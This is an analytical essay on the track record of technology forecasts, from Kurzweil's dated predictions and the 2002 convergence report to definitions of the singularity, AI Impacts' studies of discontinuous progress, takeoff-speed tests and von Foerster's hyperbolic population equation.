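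For genetics, the report predicted both control and agreement. The sickle-cell therapy and KJ Muldoon's treatment are good evidence of some control. The evidence of agreement is more mixed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sent him to prison for three years. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few with exceptions, and that none expressly permitted it. That consensus is wide, but it is about what people should not do. It may not last, since the American company Preventive announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

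Engineers still cannot produce materials with "exactly the desired properties". In 2023 Google DeepMind used AI to propose 2.2 million crystals, and judged 380,000 of them stable enough to be worth trying. A robotic laboratory in California reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed the laboratory's data and concluded that none of the 41 was new. Even if a crystal is as stable as predicted, engineers still have to work out how to make it and what it is good for.

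Reusable rockets have made launches cheaper, as predicted in the report, but nobody has profited from materials mined in space. The American probe OSIRIS-REx returned 121.6 grams of the asteroid Bennu in 2023. The mission cost about 1.2 billion dollars, or roughly ten million dollars a gram.

The report predicted that brain-machine interfaces would transform factory work, but only about 150 people have had one, mostly to move a cursor. An extrapolation from the same period shows how this could seem reasonable. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on these devices. According to the minutes, patients could send 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, in 2006, and "assuming a similar rate of progress" they would reach a speed close to natural speech in 2020.

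The date depends on whether "similar" progress means multiplying the speed by the same factor or adding the same amount. People speak about 150 words a minute, or roughly 7,200 bits at 8 bits per character. If speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, patients would reach that rate in 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits every four years, they would need more than 700 years. Actual progress fell between these projections. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues reported an implant that let a woman with ALS produce 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong when she could use a large vocabulary.

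All four visions that mainly concern information came true at least in large part, while none of the four that depend on matter, bodies or institutions fully did. If four successes were spread at random among the eight visions, they would fall on exactly those four about once in 70 tries. But the wording may explain some of the pattern, since "far more useful" is easier to satisfy than "exactly the desired properties". Two other predictions on the list don't fit the pattern. The editors promised "invulnerable data networks", which are pure information technology, but hackers break into networks every day. They also promised capable uncrewed combat vehicles, which are physical objects and are now common in war.

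### Kurzweil's dates

*So what is the singularity?* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives a timetable in question-and-answer form. Its hardware predictions became much less accurate within a decade. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected that speed to cost about 1,000 dollars by 2020, but a 700-dollar graphics card of that year managed about 3 × 10^13 in ordinary arithmetic, roughly 300 times slower than predicted. The card was faster at the lower-precision arithmetic that AI programs use, but still fell short of the prediction.

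Kurzweil thought it "conservative" to expect effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. He pointed to the Blue Brain Project, in which IBM and a Swiss laboratory led by the neuroscientist Henry Markram were building a simulation of 10,000 cortical cells. In 2015 Markram and colleagues published a model of about 31,000 cells from a rat's cortex, which fulfilled the near-term part of the forecast. Effective models of every region did not arrive by the mid-2020s, and the best-known whole-brain model in 2026 is still the simplified one of a fruit fly.

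Biotechnology was supposed to peak in the 2010s, when people would be able to overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing. American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2010 and 78.8 in 2019, according to the US National Center for Health Statistics. Kurzweil was right to pick out RNA interference, a way of switching genes off, as a promising tool. American regulators approved the first drug based on it in 2018. But most approved drugs of this kind act in the liver, where delivery is easiest, as it is for KJ's gene editor.

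Kurzweil predicted that nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s, producing tabletop devices that make almost any product and robots the size of blood cells that kill germs and correct errors in DNA. In 2018 Suping Li and colleagues injected mice with tubes of folded DNA that opened at tumours and released a clotting protein. These tubes are real nanoscale devices, but each can do only one task, and only once. Kurzweil also described an artificial red blood cell that would let a person sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours, but it exists only as a design by Freitas. The decade has three years left, which is too little time to develop a tabletop factory from a method that has so far placed 18 carbon atoms in a pattern.

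The prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks far better. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 article by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that many neuroscientists and AI researchers thought the date highly unrealistic. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, which requires a program to pass as human in two-hour interviews. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges in five-minute conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. AI models now outdo nearly everyone at programming and mathematics, though no robot can do the range of physical jobs an ordinary person can. In September 2026 Kurzweil still stood by the 2029 date, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*.

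Even if the date proves right, the reasoning behind it was partly wrong. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn the brain's methods first and add them to the "toolkit" of AI. Instead, AI reached its present level while most of the brain remained unexplained. This counts against the convergence premise, because progress in computing needed much less from neuroscience than Good and Kurzweil had supposed.

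In June 2026 Kurzweil forecast that people would reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2032. The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) describes this as the point when humans stop ageing. Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) defines it more narrowly as the point when medicine adds at least one year of healthy life for every year that passes, though people still die of accidents, violence and infections. Kurzweil's reason is that AI can search millions of possible treatments, while laboratories can test only a few. Most of the treatments Gefen describes are still in cell studies, animal trials or early human research, and many target a single disease rather than ageing in general.

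Kurzweil has made this forecast before. In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual American increase was about 0.2 years per year. In 2016 he gave the date as around 2029. The new date will be hard to check when it comes, because doctors must follow patients for a long time to learn whether a treatment adds ten years to their lives.

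### From 94 percent to 30 percent

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for readers to check its predictions, and their assessments differ widely.

| Who scored | Year described | Predictions counted | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
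| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The January figures come from IEEE Spectrum, and the October figures come from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Armstrong organised the first group of volunteers and reported both groups' results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). The percentages for the later exercise come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* In the three volunteer scorings, roughly a tenth of the judgements were that a prediction was impossible to decide.

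Readers counted 108, 147 or 172 predictions in the same chapter on 2009, depending on where they divided the sentences. This can change the result considerably. Kurzweil wrote that cars would use intelligent roads for long journeys but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer counted this as two predictions and marked the first false and the second true. Anyone who counted it as one prediction would probably have marked it false. Related predictions also fail together. Many of the failed predictions for 2019 concerned virtual reality, including one that phone calls would have three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room.

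Kurzweil also interprets his own predictions generously. He had written that people would commonly wear computers in clothing and jewellery, and he counted music players clipped to a sleeve as examples. He also marked as correct his prediction that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used" in 2009, but IEEE Spectrum replied that they were a niche product. Because the book made its predictions by decade, he classed those that looked likely to come true within a few years as "essentially correct".

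Kurzweil fairly complained that critics had picked out a handful of failures from more than a hundred predictions. Volunteers may also not know of an obscure product that fulfills a prediction, but they graded the whole list and had no reputation at stake. Their grades probably better reflect how an ordinary reader in 1999 would have understood Kurzweil.

A percentage is a poor measure of skill unless one knows how hard the predictions were. The volunteers of 2020 gave their highest mark to the statement that "the human underclass continues as an issue", which was a fairly safe prediction. Kurzweil's admirers often cite his 1990 forecast of the public internet, but according to IEEE Spectrum, the French were already using almost three million terminals by 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. But guesses as specific as Kurzweil's usually fail, so even 30 percent may be respectable.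 Armstrong called him an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did much better on software than on hardware and biology, which is roughly the division in the 2002 list. Other predictions failed because people did not want to use technology that already existed. Kurzweil thought most meetings and teaching would be remote by 2019, but people used the technology on that scale only when the pandemic forced them to in 2020, and many went back to meeting in person afterwards.

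Kurzweil may just be early. If he is ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true by 2039. The life expectancy figures don't fit either version very well, because they have hardly moved towards his target.

### Whether these texts are forecasts

Nordmann, who had helped write the European reply to the 2002 report, thinks that much writing of this kind only looks like foresight. He calls the pattern "if and then": a writer begins with something that might be possible one day, then drops the "if" and presents a consequence that needs attention now. For instance, if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some advocates of life extension conclude from this that anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in deaths.

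He finds several ways writers drop the "if". Some treat the continuation of an exponential curve as a fact. Others argue that since nobody can prove a thing impossible, everyone should prepare for it, which puts the burden of proof on doubters. Many confuse what physics permits with what people can build. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, quotes his protest that a citizen is "overtaxed" by having to prepare for everything the laws of nature allow. His protest could also apply to Altman's remark about what physics does not forbid.

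Nordmann offers global warming as a contrast. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least very likely, and then began looking for ways to slow or stop it, rather than starting with the ethics of life under water.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has a different worry, that announcing a future helps to bring it about. In a 2004 article, *Living with Uncertainty*, he and Alexei Grinbaum argued that a public forecaster therefore has to look for a future that would still come about after people had heard the forecast and reacted to it. Suppose that promising a technology in 20 years attracts enough money to deliver it in 25, while promising it in 30 years attracts less and delivers it in 30. Only the 30-year promise would come true. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, held for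 decades partly because chipmakers used it as a schedule.

Dupuy also objects to the convergence programme's view of living things and minds as a kind of machine. He thinks engineers who hold this view may feel free to start processes that organise themselves and see what happens, and that they would then lose control of their creations on purpose, not through carelessness. This charge seems overstated at least for the iLite project, whose team relies on cells to assemble themselves but spends most of its effort trying to control the result.

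Liogier (2017), in *Convergence(s) et singularité(s)*, reads the whole story as an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world. Convergence is the sign that the end is near, and the singularity is the end itself, which may be a catastrophe or a revelation. He does not dismiss the story as fiction, and he accepts that the technologies are converging. Fisher and Severini (2025) give this reading some support in *Making AI Inevitable*, where they note that Kurzweil traces his law of progress back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our "destiny". In Kurzweil's scheme, any single technology may level off as long as another takes over, so the late arrival of nanobots does not count against it.

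The singularity story resembles religious prophecy, but it could still be true, and the 20,000-dollar bet on an outcome with written rules sets it apart from most predictions of the last days. The resemblance does explain why missed dates do so little harm to the idea. Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams, extrapolating from the growth of coal mining, concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Later writers drew much the same curve with new dates.

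Such texts can affect funding even if they are not forecasts. In 2009 Markram said that scientists could build a model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission made his Human Brain Project one of its flagship programmes. In 2014, after the Commission had committed itself, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising how the project was run. By its end in 2023 the project had cost about 600 million euros. It produced brain atlases and useful software, but no simulated human brain.

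Nordmann agrees with that much. He wants ethicists to examine promises, hype and funding choices, because these already exist. He objects to debating the consequences of machines that do not exist, because people have limited attention for ethics. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defends the speculation, arguing that it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. One can also argue that a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves some preparation even if it is unlikely, but that argument applies to many unlikely outcomes and gives no way to decide which to prepare for first.

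Events since 2007 have given each side some support. The public discussed runaway nanobots at length, but they never appeared, while regulators are still dealing with the toxicity of ordinary nanoparticles, Nordmann's example of a genuine problem. But European countries had agreed in the Oviedo Convention of 1997 to prohibit heritable changes to the human genome, 15 years before anyone had a convenient tool for making them. Nordmann also considered it premature to worry about privacy from brain-reading machines, but in 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete brain data it had collected from a former senator who had bought one of its headsets.

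## What "singularity" and "a sudden change of scale" mean

People who use the word "singularity" often mean different things, and nobody has written rules for judging whether one has happened, as Kurzweil and Kapor did for their bet about 2029. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a limit on prediction and infinite progress. Another of the nine, the moment when growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, is nearly the opposite of the rest. Many writers combine several of these meanings, and Sandberg counts Vinge among them.

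### Four claims under one name

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann* (1958) as an obituary of his friend, a fellow mathematician who had worked on early computers. Ulam recalls a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live. These changes gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam does not mention thinking machines or a date, and does not say which of the two men chose the word "singularity".

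In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every value, rather than approaching a single value or infinity. Nobody can now tell whether the two men meant the term strictly, but if they did, they were talking about unpredictability more than endless growth.

Good's "intelligence explosion" is a claim about a cause, that machines will design better machines. Good required a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, so one that outdid all mathematicians but planned experiments badly would not start an explosion. He also did not say how long each round of improvement would take, and an explosion with ten years between rounds would seem gradual to the people living through it.

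Vinge adopted Good's mechanism but defined the singularity by the limits of what people can know about the future. He thought science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations now ended in something they could not imagine. In a later talk described by Centauri Dreams, he compared people trying to picture such a future to a flatworm trying to picture opera. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

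Vinge distinguished a mind that runs faster than ours from one that is better in kind. A dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. His claim that we can't predict what follows the singularity depends mostly on minds that are better in kind, since people can at least imagine a colleague who thinks very fast.

One of Vinge's four routes, improving human minds biologically, could lead to such a wall, but hardly "in the blink of an eye". Children with improved brains would need about twenty years to grow up before they could design the next improvement, whereas engineers can copy a program in minutes. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

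Kurzweil describes the singularity as "a future period" in which people combine their brains with computers. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his claim that by 2045 this merger will have multiplied human intelligence a billionfold. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, explains how he reached the date. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, each year's new computing capacity would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He ruled out the early 2030s because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough.

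The date therefore depends on how large an expansion counts as profound. If capacity doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years. Requiring a millionfold increase would put the singularity in the mid-2030s, while requiring a trillionfold increase would put it in the mid-2050s.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explains that he is comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary from behind which no light escapes, and is not claiming that anything becomes infinite. The horizon is hard to see past, but he thinks people can still reason about what lies beyond it. He also agrees that the singularity is "not a discrete event". The metaphor fits this, because a person falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon.

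### Acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) concludes that all careful accounts of a singularity share three parts: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human range. This is true only if "discontinuity" is read loosely, because Eden includes turning points that last several decades. The table shows which parts each claim needs, using a stricter reading in which discontinuity means a break. It includes the physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a critic.

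| Claim | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reports him | Needed | Needed, in human affairs | Not needed |
| Good | Needed, through feedback | Only if each round is quick | Needed |
| Vinge | Expected as a result | Needed, in what people can predict | Needed |
| Kurzweil | Needed | Not needed | Needed, through merger |
| Chaisson | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |

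Chaisson compares systems by how much energy flows through each kilogram of them per second. The rate for a resting human body is thousands of times the Sun's, and it has risen from galaxies to living things to societies. He expects superintelligence to be the next step, but sees no reason to consider it more important than earlier ones. A step that looks ordinary over billions of years can still be abrupt for the people living through it, so we can infer little from Chaisson's argument about what the next few decades will be like.

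Eden also complains that people confuse two scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which people do. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably the easier way to reach superintelligence, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. So far he seems to have been wrong, since AI has advanced much further than brain implants.

A change can also look sudden without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human ability stays constant and machine ability rises in a straight line. If everyone scores between 95 and 100 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain a point a year, the best machine is worse than every person for 95 years. Five years later it is better than nearly all of them. Observers who had only noticed whether machines could beat people would be astonished.

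### Why an exponential curve has no knee

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that exponential growth begins almost unnoticeably and turns explosive "beyond the knee of the curve". The blog post *singularity is near* (2005) objected that exponential curves have no knees. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) makes the same point, explaining that the apparent knee moves when the vertical scale changes.

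A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year has the value 2^t after t years. On charts covering different numbers of years, each just tall enough for its last value, the curve seems to leave the bottom at about a tenth of the full height.

| Chart ends in year | Value at the top | Curve reaches a tenth of the height |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | Year 6.7 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Year 16.7 |
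| 30 | About 1 billion | Year 26.7 |

The knee always appears 3.3 years before the end of the chart. The knee of the 20-year chart, at year 16.7, is only a ten-thousandth of the way up the 30-year chart, where the curve looks flat. This is because 2^(t + s) equals 2^s times 2^t, so any later stretch of the curve is an earlier stretch multiplied by a constant. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the whole curve is a straight line. The writer Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in The Technium, an online book, that if something grows exponentially, the point where it seems to shoot up to infinity will always be "just about now".

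Kurzweil conceded to Kelly that an exponential curve looks the same at every point, but argued that its effects do not. When Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million along the same curve and changed the world. This is a fair reply, but it places the special point in the effects of growth rather than in the curve. The growth rate does not show how large a network must be before it changes how people shop or get their news, so somebody has to find that out separately.

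Modis tried another way to locate the knee. He argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, which resembles an exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. In his examples, including American oil production and world population, growth began to have serious effects at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. If this pattern holds, anything already transforming society would have at most a fourteenfold increase left, far short of a billionfold.

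His method requires knowing the ceiling, and he put two ceilings too low. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold. The Intel chip he expected in 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, and an Apple chip from 2023 has 92 billion, about thirty times as many. He also thought American internet use had levelled off at 72 percent of the population, but it later passed 90 percent.

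A hyperbolic curve does have a special point. If a quantity doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5, and so on, an infinite number of doublings fits into 100 years, and stretching the axis does not move that date. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* explains a mathematical singularity as a point where a growth rate goes to infinity. Sandberg warns against dismissing the whole idea because of this infinity, since hardly anyone believes in infinite progress. A formula can describe growth well for a long time and fail only near the end.

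Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the largest British Royal Navy ships had grown along a roughly hyperbolic curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Shortly before that date, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. It lost money for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

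### Three tests for "sudden"

One test of whether a change is sudden compares it with the past trend. Suppose a machine's output had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate but took five years, so the new design arrived 95 years early. For exponential trends, the same comparison uses doublings instead of units.

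Whether a change looks sudden can depend on how often it is measured. For example, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell as far in the four years after October 2007 as it would have fallen in over 16 years at the earlier rate. The first and last figures for those four years, taken alone, show a jump of about 12 years ahead of the earlier trend, but figures for every few months show a steeper slope with no single step anywhere near ten years.

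Another test compares how long a change takes with how long institutions need to respond. A change that takes ten years may be slow for a company, about right for a drug regulator and too fast for a treaty. Institutions can also speed up. In 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus's genome becoming public, though developing and authorising a vaccine had usually taken many years. Under this test, a technology can therefore be sudden in one country but not in another.

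AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* explains a third test, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. A takeoff, meaning AI's rise from slight to overwhelming influence, is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and fast otherwise. At 3 percent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is about six times as fast as ordinary growth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

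AI Impacts looked for periods in history that would count as fast under the same four-to-one ratio, and found two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, when no earlier doubling had taken 4,000 years or less. Something similar probably happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Figures for such early periods are very uncertain. It found no such case after 3000 BC.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that Christiano's test can count a takeoff as fast even when AI grows at a steady rate. Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 units a year and does not grow, while AI starts at 1 unit and quadruples its output every year. Total output in successive years is then 101, 104, 116, 164 and 356. The first one-year doubling begins when total output has risen by only half since the start, so the takeoff counts as fast. The test measures suddenness in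 the economy, which can differ from suddenness in the technology.

The word "slow" also misleads people. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that Christiano's supporters use "slow" to mean "smooth". A smooth change may well finish earlier than a sudden one, because people put weaker AI to work along the way.

### AI Impacts' search for jumps

The largest study of sudden technical change, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), compares advances with past trends. It was meant to show how likely a jump in AI might be, and Katja Grace and three colleagues expanded it until 2020. The researchers gathered about ninety suggested cases, partly by asking people on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends, and looked for points that arrived more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend.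 They called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of earlier progress, and robust if the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

They found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large, spread over 20 of the 38 trends. Only 14 jumps were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. The results depended heavily on the kind of measure.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps over 10 years | Jumps over 100 years |
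|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as brightness of lights | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of products, such as cotton cleaned per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Jumps were common in features such as height or size, and rare in measures closer to what the product was for. Six trends are too few to prove much, but a plausible explanation is that people look hard for small improvements in the measures they care about, so those measures improve gradually. In ancient Egypt, there was little need for the tallest possible building until a king wanted one. Record heights had taken seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres.

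The ten events are Djoser's pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor of 1987. Several of these were less of a break than they look. For example, the first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship.

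Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for 16 years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole distance. When they did so in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liners. Grace argues that somebody who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the jump in missiles in the same way. A predictable jump may still be very disruptive, but it does not create Vinge's wall.

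Both AI trends in the study were smooth by this standard. The best chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition made no such jump in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known competition, although researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with.

These figures depend on judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* says that if a trend is flat until 1967 and then steep, the researchers might count progress only from 1967. Including the flat years would make later points look more surprising. The team also chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and says its results are at most a loose upper bound for technology in general. A separate, quicker survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guessed that about four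 (8 percent) would prove large and robust, compared with 32 percent of AI Impacts' trends.

Large jumps happen in perhaps one technology out of ten. But each jump was in a single measure, such as height or speed, while the suddenness premise is about what people can do in general. The only broad measure AI Impacts checked was world output, and it found no comparable break there in 5,000 years.

### Measuring the scale of intervention

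One can measure a change of scale by comparing technologies by smallest part, largest system and time taken. Side effects, such as the change to the whole atmosphere from burning coal, do not count because people could not have chosen the result.

| Technology | Smallest part chosen | Largest system altered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing atoms by machine | A pair of carbon atoms | A pattern of 18 atoms | Many images per transfer |
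| Making chips | Features tens of nanometres wide or less | A chip with about 100 billion transistors | About three months |
| Rewriting the yeast genome | One DNA letter | All 16 chromosomes | Nearly 20 years |
| KJ Muldoon's gene therapy | One DNA letter | Some of one child's liver cells | Six months |

The three parts have to belong to one technology, so the best entries from each column can't be combined to claim that people can now arrange atoms in large systems within months. Chip-making does best overall because it combines very small parts with an enormous number of them, but it works only on flat wafers of a few materials. Drexler's factory would have controlled single molecules and produced one-kilogram objects within an hour. That would be a change of scale in all three respects, and a sudden one if it came far ahead of the trends in existing methods.

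### Nuclear weapons, factories and gene editing

Nuclear weapons made the largest jump of any modern technology in the study, except for the Eiffel Tower's jump in height. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT by weight to about twice its power. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945 had 4,500 times the power of TNT for its weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about 7,000 years of progress, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend. By 1960, nuclear weapons had reached 5 million times the power of TNT for their weight, according to Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*.

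The jump does not appear in the cost of explosive power. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 including development. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but they do not suggest that the first nuclear weapons were cheap explosives.

The atomic bomb was also more sudden for some people than for others. Physicists had studied radioactivity since 1896, discovered fission at the end of 1938 and tested a bomb in July 1945. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible until a few years before they existed. The people of Hiroshima had no warning when the bomb was dropped on them three weeks after the test. Governments took until 1968 to agree on a treaty against the spread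 of nuclear weapons.

In a LessWrong discussion, *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argues that people give too much credit for the atomic bomb to the physics of the explosion and too little to the work of producing uranium and plutonium. Another replies that anyone can make a break in history disappear by choosing a convenient measure and period. The Manhattan Project gives some support to both. About 90 percent of its money went on factories and nuclear material, so the work was gradual, but the increase in explosive energy could not be, because no explosive has an energy between chemical and nuclear that could have served as an intermediate step.

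The atomic bomb is a less clear example of a change of scale than its energy suggests. In March 1945, 279 American bombers burned a larger area of Tokyo in one night than a single bomber destroyed at Hiroshima in August. The largest system that people could destroy had not grown, but they needed far fewer aircraft to destroy it. The bomb's designers also did not control single nuclei. They brought together enough material for a chain reaction to split them.

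The Industrial Revolution changed far more, but it fails nearly every test of suddenness. British output per person grew by about half a percent a year or less between 1760 and 1830, and even at half a percent, doubling takes about 140 years. World output passed Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet single tasks changed very fast. By Harold Catling's estimates, hand spinners in India needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton, and workers with a spinning machine of 1780 needed about 2,000. Cotton was a small part of the economy, so this twenty-five-fold gain barely raised total output. The change was also fast for Britain's handloom weavers, whose number fell from roughly 240,000 in 1820 to about 40,000 in 1850, within one working life.

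In 1978, Michael Smith and colleagues published a way to change a single chosen letter of DNA in a test tube, and later gene editing did not make the smallest part any smaller. Later advances did change the scale in two other ways, by saving time and by extending the work to larger systems. Geneticists had needed a year or more to breed a mouse with one chosen mutation. In 2013, Haoyi Wang and colleagues made mice with several mutations in about a month using CRISPR, which Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues had described in 2012. The largest system grew more slowly, from cells in a dish to living patients, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment 11 years after the 2012 paper.

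For laboratory geneticists this was sudden by any ordinary standard. Patients waited about as long as they do for many new drugs, and there has been no visible effect on world output. Lawmakers had partly anticipated it in the Oviedo Convention, but China had never signed, so the convention did not bind He Jiankui.

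## Whether history shows growth heading for a singular date

Only a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Predicting such a date from history therefore requires showing that something important, such as population or economic output, has grown hyperbolically and will continue to. The best-known attempt put the date at Friday 13 November 2026.

### How a formula reaches infinity

One equation covers both exponential and hyperbolic growth:

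dN/dt = kN^(1+e)

Here N is the size of whatever is growing, say the number of people, and t is the time in years. The left side, dN/dt, is the number of people added per year. The constant k sets the general pace, and e sets how strongly the growth rate rises with N. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate, kN^e. If e is zero, the growth rate is k at every size, which is exponential growth. If e is 1, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate.

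To solve the equation, put everything that contains N on one side and add up the changes since year zero, when the size was N0. For any e above zero, the result is

1/N^e = 1/N0^e − ekt

The right side falls by the same amount, ek, every year. When it reaches zero, N is infinite, and this happens at

t = 1/(ekN0^e)

Since kN0^e is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1/(e × that rate). A population that starts out growing by 1 percent a year reaches infinity in 100 years if e is 1, and in 1,000 years if e is 0.1.

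Each doubling uses up the same share of the remaining time. When e is 1, that share is half, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But doubling times can also shrink without leading to a singular date. If the first doubling takes 50 years, the second a half of 50, the third a third of 50, and so on, the total time grows without limit, so N is finite in every year. To show that growth is heading for a singular date, we therefore need evidence that the doubling time is shrinking quickly enough, and historical figures are often too rough to settle that.

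### Von Foerster's equation

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, suggested that people might be different because they communicate. A larger population can cooperate better against nature, so it might also grow faster. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted the equation to them. With t as the calendar year, they got

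N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The power 0.99 equals 1/e, so e was about 1.01, which means the growth rate had been almost exactly proportional to the number of people. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent.

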